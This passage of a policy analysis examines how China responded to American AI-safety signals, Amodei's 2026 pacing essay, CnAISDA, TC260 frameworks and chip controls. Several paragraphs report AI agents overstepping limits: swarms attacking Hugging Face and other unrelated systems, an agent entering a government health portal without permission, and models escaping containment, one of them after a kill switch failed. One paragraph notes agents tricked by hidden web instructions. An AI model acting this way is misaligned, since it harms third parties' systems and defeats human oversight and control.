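On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that made it much harder for editors to leave out China. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

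He proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes the essay as setting out four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

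The plan also includes measures against China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. Amodei wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible because he thinks they can slow down only by as much as they lead.

If the American lead were seven months, the United States could slow down by up to seven months before China caught up. If tighter controls increased the lead to thirteen months, it could slow down by up to thirteen, and American researchers would have six more months for safety work because China would be six months further behind. An American who fears a Chinese lead can see this as prudence, but an official in Beijing can see it as a plan to gain time for American safety work by holding back Chinese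 progress.

Amodei says that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. But WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also warns a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. According to the New Indian Express article, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. That sentence was probably the easiest part of the essay for a Chinese safety advocate to use.

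### The official reply

Reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the essay two days later. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. He called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development.

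Guo didn't directly address the idea of slowing down, as Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* points out. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported his words in Chinese, and they are closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" than to "fear-mongering". The "threat" could be from AI or from China. Etnet took it to mean AI in its headline, but the phrase fits Amodei's essay in both senses.

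Xinhua's English report leaves out the most controversial part of the essay, about chips, distillation and the American lead. It says that Amodei wanted companies to slow down because of growing fears that people would misuse AI, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Someone who read only this report would think that Beijing had dismissed the slowdown itself as fear-mongering.

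Relations between Anthropic and the Chinese government were already bad that week. A few days earlier, another ministry spokesperson had accused critics of smearing China when reporters asked about Anthropic's claim that it had stopped Beijing-linked actors from using its Claude models. The FBI and two other American agencies had also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, an accusation China's commerce ministry called groundless. Amodei could therefore have received a hostile answer even if his essay had said less about China.

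The day after the essay came out, Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, said in an editorial that the essay looked like a call for global safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to Forbes BiH, the newspaper said that Amodei wanted to stifle China's development first and then offer it conditional talks about slowing down.

This summary is hostile but has a basis in the essay. Amodei does want to restrict China's access to chips, and he wants the United States to be ahead when it negotiates. However, he says the three steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with China would not have to wait until the gap had widened. His first step also imposes a burden on Anthropic and requires nothing of China. The newspaper is right about how the plan would affect China's chip supply, but it offers little evidence that the whole essay was meant to hold China back.

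Three days later, the newspaper extended its argument to the whole American debate. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that American executives who want a slowdown and American politicians who reject one both aim to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants its competitors to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong, who works for a trade association, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Judging by their job titles, neither man specialises in AI safety.

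The two American camps are unlikely to be working together, since President Trump described calls for his government to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy". But Qi has better evidence that both want America to stay ahead. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium because it would make the United States lose its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create, and also that America had to stay ahead of China. A Chinese reader can see that Amodei's opponents in Washington want the same lead he does, without believing that the two camps are coordinating.

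### Scepticism outside the state media

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment examined whether this official hostility was typical of Chinese opinion. They drew on foreign ministry statements, editorials in Global Times and China Daily, coverage in technology and business media, and conversations with people who work on Chinese AI policy. They found that much of the technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it.

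Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official Chinese attacks mostly concerned how Amodei and other Americans talk about China. The editorials accused American companies and security officials of smearing China to justify export controls, enormous spending, and regulations that would keep smaller American competitors out. China Daily also criticised the American belief that AI is an "existential, winner-take-all contest". Only a few of the arguments dealt with pacing. Sheehan and Zhuang think this was predictable, because the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before it considers any policy proposal that comes with it.

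Coverage in the technology and business press was calmer, and much of it was factual. For example, a Sina Finance article tracked which executives supported pacing, and an article in The Paper described the different camps. Both outlets had also covered the earlier Western essays, so the neutral style that AI Frontiers found seems to have continued after the official attack, at least in part of the press.

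The sceptics whom Sheehan and Zhuang describe mainly doubted the motives of those who called for a slowdown and whether a slowdown was feasible. American critics raise both doubts too, so neither depends on nationalism or on orders from the Party. The New Indian Express article illustrates the doubt about feasibility. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

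In the conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and were interested in pacing as one response. If they can advise officials, this is the most encouraging evidence in the study for anyone who hopes American warnings can help, but it is also the hardest to check. People may express more interest to a visiting American researcher than they would in a meeting in Beijing, or they may speak more honestly in private than in public. Their concern may also come mostly from the incidents themselves rather than from Amodei.

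Some interest in cooperation predated the essay. In June 2026, Tsinghua CISS published a collection in which Xiao Qian argued that the two countries should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation. By then, the centre had held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. These were Track II talks, held between scholars and former officials rather than governments. People who took part in them would have known about AI's risks without the American executive's essay.

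Comments by two analysts in a Guardian article, which the Greek news site enikos.gr summarised, help explain how scepticism about a slowdown can coexist with concern about risk. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was certainly not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms, because it saw their appeals for one as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

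TC260's Framework 3.0, published the same week, gives both of them some support. It covers the two developments that alarmed Amodei, but it also lists export controls, the remedy he proposed, as a safety risk.

Speaking to WYSO, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power. A Chinese advocate of cooperation will probably have to answer her question before persuading anyone in the economic ministries.

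### A different story about AI

Chinese officials may also discount American warnings because they think about AI differently. Sheehan, an expert on China and AI whom Thompson consulted, thinks that China's leaders, unlike Americans, don't fit each new development into a story about AGI. They care more about AI than about any other technology, he said, but mainly because it can improve many industries.

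If Sheehan is right, the way an American describes an incident affects how far the warning gets. An official can accept that AI agents broke into a company's computers without believing anything about AGI. To accept that the same break-in shows superintelligence is near, the official must also accept a much larger theory. Amodei's essay falls between the two, starting from a real incident and then predicting what a more capable swarm could do within a year.

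Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, suggested to Thompson that the science fiction Western AI developers read when they were young has shaped how they talk about AI, though he called this "sort of a hot take". It could help explain why such language has little effect on Chinese officials, but the Chinese public doesn't seem to need that background to take an interest in dramatic warnings. AI Era told its readers that a sword of Damocles was hanging over humanity, and *AI 2027*, which is written as a story about the future, was one of the two most widely read essays in the media study.

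The experts also doubted the American view of what winning would mean. Sheehan thinks the two countries really are in a prisoner's dilemma, but he doubts that superintelligence would give one of them the "decisive strategic advantage" that many people in American national security expect. Bessent has said, in Sheehan's paraphrase, that if America loses to China in AI, "it's all over". Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find it hard to believe that AI would let one country disable another's nuclear forces.

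Statements like Bessent's can weaken an American warning in Beijing and are unlikely to make Chinese officials more cautious. An official who believes him has a strong reason to race, and one who doesn't may start to doubt other American claims about AI, including those about safety.

However, Chinese researchers are publishing more papers about what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human involvement. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson also quotes, links the Chinese expectation of slow progress through robots to China's current strength in manufacturing and shortage of chips. If China gets more computing power, its researchers may therefore take the American warnings about self-improvement more seriously.

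These accounts agree more than independent accounts would. Sheehan co-wrote the Carnegie study, gave Thompson several of his main answers, and did the research behind the media study's theory of influence. He knows the subject very well, but if he has misjudged Chinese policy circles, all three could share his mistake. Schneider and Martin Chorzempa, another of Thompson's experts, also work for American organisations and interpret the Chinese debate from outside.

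### The messenger and the demand

Four American messages in 2026 make it possible to compare the effect of the messenger with the effect of the demand.

| Message | What it said | Response in China |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's January essay | Powerful AI is dangerous, and the Communist Party is a threat | Mostly neutral coverage that seldom mentioned US-China competition |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's panel, April | AI could end humanity, and an international treaty could help | A widely republished commentary that stressed both points |
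| Altman, Anthropic executives and over 1,000 AI company employees, June and July | Safety may require slower progress | Some press coverage, but no official statement |
| Amodei's September essay | Slow down, keep the lead and tighten export controls | Official attacks, and scepticism elsewhere |

The demands in American warnings seem to matter more to Beijing than who delivers them. If the messenger mattered most, Beijing would probably have attacked sooner, since Amodei wrote both the first message and the last, and executives from his company helped deliver the third. Calls to slow down drew no official reply in June or July, and the reply in September was mostly about containment. Sanders's panel included the Chinese scientists Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and the commentary on it presented his idea for a treaty sympathetically.

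The demands don't explain everything, however. Amodei's January essay was also hostile to the Party, yet the media study found coverage of it in only one state-affiliated outlet, The Paper. One likely reason for the difference is that his proposal got more attention in September. The heads of two competing companies endorsed it, reporters asked the foreign ministry about it, and Xi was due to meet Trump less than two weeks later. By then, China needed a position on a subject that officials could ignore in January.

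The messenger probably matters more to specialists, many of whom doubt the motives behind the proposal. Anthropic gave them reason to in May 2026, when it published a paper describing two futures for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China keeps pace and AI comes under "authoritarian" leadership. The paper recommended stronger efforts to keep restricted chips away from Chinese companies. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticised the company for treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, so sceptics could suspect a commercial motive.

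Chinese readers would have less reason to suspect the motives of a scientist with nothing to sell, but they would still not know how anyone could verify a slowdown. Reports of specific incidents reduce both problems, because Chinese experts can examine the evidence without trusting the company's motives and respond to it without agreeing to slow down. Chinese officials have already cited American incidents in their own warnings about loss of control. They give much less weight to an appeal for everyone to slow down when it comes from the leading country and includes a plan to keep that lead.

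The clearest test would be for Amodei to propose the same slowdown without the export controls, which he hasn't done. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", though it also welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Chinese editors came closer to such a test in January, when many printed his warnings without his remarks about the Party. That version reached a large audience, which reacted mostly calmly, but nobody has yet connected it to a change in Chinese policy.

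## Do Chinese government measures follow American signals?

The Chinese government issued guidance on AI safety after Washington took up the subject in 2023, and issued more after Washington dropped it in 2025. The table compares the main US government signals with what Beijing did in the year after each one.

| American signal | Cost to the sender | Chinese measures in the following year | Rival causes |
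|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023: executive order on AI, new AI safety institute | Moderate: new duties for developers, but a later president could cancel them | Talks in Geneva, Party call for AI safety oversight, city safety laboratories, first safety framework | ChatGPT, the British summit, Xi's own governance initiative |
| January–June 2025: order revoked, Vance's speech in Paris, institute renamed | Low: the new administration wanted lighter rules anyway | CnAISDA, Politburo session on AI, emergency guidelines, second safety framework | DeepSeek, national security planning, a chance to lead |
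| May–September 2026: agreement to hold AI talks, voluntary White House accord with AI companies | Low: neither binds a developer | Third safety framework, work on a standard for AI agents (so far) | Claude Mythos Preview, escaped AI agents, OpenClaw |
| September–November 2026: Trump calls safety warnings a "hoax" and rejects global AI rules | Low | Too early to tell | |
| November 2026: new chip controls | High: lost sales, risk to a trade truce | Threats of countermeasures (so far) | |

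The United States gave up less to send its signals of concern about safety than to send the signal of rivalry in the last row. Of the safety signals, the 2023 order came closest to requiring a substantial sacrifice, but it lasted less than fifteen months. This record can't show how Beijing would respond to a strict American safety law, because Washington hasn't passed one.

Timing is also weak evidence, because China produces so many documents on AI. If it issued an average of three notable safety measures a year, at random times and regardless of American actions, the chance that at least one would fall in the year after any given American act would be 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 percent. The actual measures are more regular. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a safety framework every September since 2024, so one now follows every American act within a year. Better evidence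 of American influence would be a jump in the force of Chinese measures, a Chinese document that refers to the American act, or an account from someone involved.

### The signals of 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Days later, at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, his government announced an institute to test advanced models for dangers.

On 17 October 2023, less than two weeks before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, his Commerce Department tightened export controls on chips. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rules covered more kinds of chips and chipmaking equipment, extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, and added 13 organisations to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. Chinese officials trying to judge Washington's intentions could consider both the order and the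 controls, and the controls affected China directly.

A former Biden administration official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American requests to discuss AI safety "a cold shoulder." The Chinese were unhappy about export controls and didn't want the conversation while competition was intensifying. By this account, they later changed their minds because they realised that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead, and they saw little downside. The official leaves open whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over."

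This is an American official's guess at Chinese motives. But the official doesn't claim that the overtures convinced Beijing of American good faith, which someone who worked on them would have liked to report. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegates wanted relief from export controls, according to a Carnegie Endowment article.

The Chinese measures that followed the order are hard to attribute to it. TC260 wrote its first framework to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which came out on 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden signed the order. The registration system for chatbots, the strictest Chinese control at the time, came from rules issued in July 2023. Shanghai set up an AI safety laboratory in July 2024 and Beijing set one up that September, but Concordia AI found no news of activity at the Shanghai laboratory by the end of the year.

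Safety research also grew. *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months. But papers take months to write, so many of these researchers must have started before the order. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier explains the growth at least as well.

### How China got a counterpart institute

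The founding of CnAISDA is better evidence than any of these measures, because Singer and colleagues traced it using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. Its founders already had standing. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi had been warning about severe risks for years. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads Tsinghua CISS, became the association's public champion, although its website doesn't mention her.

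The Bletchley summit gave this group a reason to want a Chinese AI safety institute. Britain had invited China despite considerable controversy, and both Britain and the United States announced safety institutes there. Some of China's leading AI thinkers saw a chance for formal cooperation if China had one too. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the US-based scientist Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July the Party's Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, and some people took this as a sign that the leadership was interested.

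Several groups then competed to become the Chinese institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent the official body. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later headed a safety institute for the city of Beijing. In September he showed the United Nations a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network," a translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Months passed without an official announcement.

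CnAISDA debuted in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among the bidders. Members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI, and CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy. Another member, a centre under the same ministry, works on industrial development and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to balance the safety advocates. The network's name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

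It is unclear how much the government backs CnAISDA. Fu wrote that it had government support when it was founded, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same researchers, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission later confirmed this publicly. The commission is the planning agency that has pushed for economic evaluations of new regulations, so its approval suggests that officials responsible for growth didn't expect CnAISDA to hinder their work.

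They had little reason to. In 2025 CnAISDA had no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do, and it has no authority to impose safety requirements on developers.

### How much the American institute contributed

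Foreign safety institutes, taken together, almost certainly contributed to the creation of CnAISDA, which exists mainly to talk to foreign counterparts and would have had little purpose without them. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris notes that various countries have set up safety institutes to speed up evaluation, research and standard setting, which are largely the three tasks that Britain gave its own institute in 2023.

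The American contribution is much harder to isolate. Britain organised the summit and invited China, and ten jurisdictions had institutes by the time of the Paris meeting. If Washington had never created an institute, Beijing would still have seen an international group forming and would probably have wanted to join.

China wanted that seat partly because others had left it out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes how the institutes formed an official network without China, and China's role in their meetings and joint tests remained uncertain. The American institute was the network's first chair. The Chinese founders needed to believe only that other countries were making decisions without them, not that America was cautious. The counterpart route is therefore more reliable than reassurance, because it works even on people who distrust Washington.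 This also helps explain why the founders created an organisation for attending meetings.

Fu's argument in support of CnAISDA shows how much the imported idea had to change. She defended open-source models, the speciality of Chinese developers, against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that such models might be easier to misuse but said their openness helps people find problems. Her position may well be sincere, and no Chinese company would object to it.

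Since then, American actions have made the seat less useful. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of AI, a CnAISDA member, on the Entity List. The listing allows non-commercial contact, but American researchers can't be sure where the limits are, and many will prefer to stay away. Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with CnAISDA and thought Britain or Singapore might be more willing.

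Appointments, budgets, rules and company practice can show whether CnAISDA's founders gained influence at home. CnAISDA gave existing experts a platform, but there is no visible sign of new posts or money, and it has produced no binding rules. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, it got Chinese developers to repeat their 2024 safety pledge, though DeepSeek did not take part. That October, the researchers who had called its founding a significant victory for the advocates concluded that it had taken "little substantive action" on global-scale risks. In July 2026 it was still mainly bringing people together for meetings. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes one such meeting, on how to evaluate advanced AI and set standards for it.

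Ministries and CnAISDA's member institutions have done the practical work. ChinAI reported that CAICT opened a new round of safety assessments in 2026 and invited Chinese companies to register. Zhou Bowen, whom CnAISDA's website lists among its leaders, now also chairs a group that writes AI safety standards. Singer and colleagues had predicted this kind of effect, expecting CnAISDA's members to gain political capital from its launch. But Zhou already ran one of China's most important laboratories, and CAICT was testing models before CnAISDA existed, so both might have done the same without it.

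### The year Washington changed its mind

If Chinese safety work depended on American encouragement, it should have slowed in 2025, when that encouragement weakened. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January. In Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although it kept many of its main functions.

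Senior Chinese officials continued to warn about AI. In January Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, said at Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino," a likely danger that people neglect. He also compared safety to the brakes a driver needs to accelerate with confidence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The Politburo held its study session on AI in April. In May Chinese and British officials held their first government dialogue on AI, and in July CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on safety at the Shanghai conference. TC260 published its emergency guidelines and second safety framework in September.

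Hostile acts by Washington didn't end this either. At the end of that September, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on its control list. Liu (2025) reports in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies. A month later, Xi told Trump that their countries had good prospects for cooperation in AI. Concordia AI noted that the American side didn't acknowledge that the subject had come up.

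China's binding rules changed much less than its guidance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* explains that the country's first national standards on AI security, finalized that spring, dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks. Late in the year, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. The safety work that survived the American reversal was therefore mostly speeches, meetings and guidance, which were easy to continue. China's persistence would be more impressive if it had kept demanding requirements on its own laboratories while America dropped them.

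A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how far one such year should change anyone's mind. Suppose the probability that Chinese work would continue in 2025 was 0.8 if American signals had no effect and 0.5 if they did, since other causes could still have kept it going. Someone who began with a 50 percent belief that signals matter should now lower it to 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 38 percent.

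The shift is small because there has been only one clear reversal, and because we can't observe what China would have done in 2025 under a different American president. The events of that year are evidence against the strong form of the claim, that Chinese safety advocates can't make progress without encouragement from Washington. The weaker form, that they would have made more progress with encouragement, could still be true. For example, China might have passed a law on frontier testing if America had one too.

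### Why Chinese work continued

China had its own reasons to pay attention to AI risk in 2025. DeepSeek's success meant that a dangerous model might come from a Chinese laboratory, and Singer and colleagues think this possibility would worry the leadership more than foreign products that most citizens can't use. AI Safety in China found that AI safety gained attention in national security planning throughout early 2025.

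Bureaucratic routine probably mattered as well. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as in no rush to issue new binding laws and as maintaining its influence through TC260's annual updates. On this account, a framework would have appeared in September 2025 regardless of what Vance said in Paris. Routine explains the framework's date better than its content, because an agency that only wanted to stay visible could have written about deepfakes again. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He also mentioned the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily.

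Beijing may also have seen a chance to lead when Washington turned away from AI safety and left a gap in international discussions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced support for a new global AI organisation. It was established in Shanghai a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

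This ambition explains well what China did in front of foreigners, including CnAISDA's launch and the talks with Britain, but it can't explain emergency guidelines written for Chinese agencies. Much of the diplomacy also concerned access to AI rather than its dangers. For example, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. AI Frontiers judged that China put development ahead of frontier safety in its foreign policy as well as at home.

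If leadership was the motive, American indifference may have helped Chinese safety advocates more than American concern would have. Beijing gains more from sending Yao or Fu to a summit where the Americans dismiss AI safety. The claim that American concern strengthens these advocates would then be backwards, at least in diplomacy.

A third possibility is that the measures of 2025 were late results of the signals of 2023. CnAISDA appeared at the Paris summit about fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, and committees that had begun work under Biden would not have stopped as soon as Trump took office. But if the delay can be long enough, almost any Chinese measure can be credited to almost any American one. The explanation can still be tested, because if it is right, the effect should fade. CnAISDA fits this pattern, since it started with official support and then acquired no staff or powers.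 The TC260 frameworks do not, because each has described loss of control more seriously than the one before, and the strongest came out nearly three years after Biden's order.

Domestic motives therefore explain most of the guidance for Chinese agencies and developers, and China's wish to lead explains most of the diplomacy. Delay is a good explanation only for CnAISDA.

### Mythos and the escaped agents

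In 2026 Beijing received much stronger warnings about AI, none of which came from American attempts at reassurance. One came from inside China in March, when the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security both warned the public about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with wide access to its users' computers. The team's concerns included the risk that instructions hidden in web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. The ministry called its guide the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI. TC260 then produced a report on agent safety that proposed eight new standards, although it had already made agents a priority for the year.

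In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited group only. On 8 May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued that the resulting security concerns called for talks between the American and Chinese governments. A week later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold them. The agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

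The agreement could be China's response to a more cautious America, but the Trump administration had itself begun by dismissing AI safety, and whatever changed its mind may also have changed China's. If Mythos alarmed both governments, each would have become more willing to talk even if neither had influenced the other. Similarly, ChatGPT may have prompted both governments to act in 2023.

Mythos alarmed governments because it could break into computer systems, and Beijing would presumably have worried at least as much if Anthropic had sold it to everyone. Limiting access could still count as a signal, because Anthropic gave up sales to do it, and that restraint may have made the danger more believable. But a limited release can also look unfriendly to those left out. By July, the United States and China were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at each other's frontier models,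 according to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech in Shanghai.

The incidents with American AI agents came next. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. A United Nations scientific panel later treated the break-in as real-world evidence about loss of control. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes the panel's co-chair, Bengio, who said a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside a laboratory. In September, companies and governments disclosed more cases. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) lists failures to contain models at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health portal without permission in June. On 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed, and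 a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually.

Chinese officials have drawn on such incidents in their own warnings, including in TC260's third framework. References like these are much better evidence of influence than the order of events, because they show what the writers had in mind.

The incidents can't explain everything, though. Xi spoke about forestalling loss of control on 17 July, but OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely Hugging Face attackers until 20 July, according to its technical report, so Xi's speechwriters must have had other reasons. The third framework came out in September because of the annual schedule, so the incidents probably affected its content more than its date.

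Beijing's most detailed warnings thus appeared in the same month that the American president belittled the danger. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that safety warnings were a "hoax," and that he offered companies a voluntary framework in place of what he called "overly burdensome regulation." Chinese officials seem to have paid more attention to what American AI did than to what the American government said about it.

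They could do so because Americans disclosed much of what went wrong. An American rule that required companies to publish such incidents might therefore help safety advocates in China more than a presidential statement of concern would, even if its drafters never thought about China. It would also give China's development-first camp more examples of American carelessness.

### Chip controls before the Shenzhen summit

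On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that exporters also need licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. The effect could be large. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

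The rule had more to do with a dispute in Washington than with AI safety. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it after the Commerce Department had resisted such restrictions for some time. Commerce was also under public pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips that American officials had been investigating since 2024. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* reports that Trump said one of the two cabinet secretaries involved wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blow-up."

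Beijing had seen such mixed messages before. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that around the time of the May summit, a congressional committee advanced a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Anthropic published its paper warning about loopholes in the export controls. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A rule that cuts off computing power days before talks on AI safety makes that accusation easier to believe, whatever its authors intended. China has been building up controls too, and in October it introduced its own restrictions on AI exports.

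Some Americans think pressure works. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that only maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. If he is right, the November rule should make China more willing to accept limits over the following months. The earlier record gives his view little support. Beijing responded coldly to American safety overtures while controls were tightening in 2023, and the former Biden official cited the controls as one reason.

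China's immediate response to the new rule was angry but restrained. The foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and going against what the two sides had agreed, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any foreign leader since taking power. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says officials in Beijing knew that divisions within the administration were driving the curbs. That gave them a reason to stay close to the president.

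Trump told the gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements. Xi asked for coordination to prevent risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of their meeting mentions neither the chip controls nor any specific agreed safety mechanism, according to HeadTopics and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had said much the same about human control in July, so neither the White House accord in September nor the chip controls in November seems to have changed what he says about AI risk.

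## What has made Chinese AI companies more cautious

In 2024, Chinese AI companies began promising to test for severe dangers, but few published any results over the next two years. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed an international pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists MiniMax and 01.AI as the other Chinese signatories. Each company promised to decide in advance how much risk it would tolerate, not to develop or deploy a model that it couldn't keep below that level, and to publish its plan for doing so. None of the three Chinese companies has published a plan. Some companies outside China have also broken this promise, bringing the total to eight of the twenty signatories.

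The Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 also committed its signatories to keep testing their models after release, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The July 2025 version extended the pledge to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

In the same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework that they hoped other developers would adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. For example, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Its developer might then have to stop work on it or keep it from the public.

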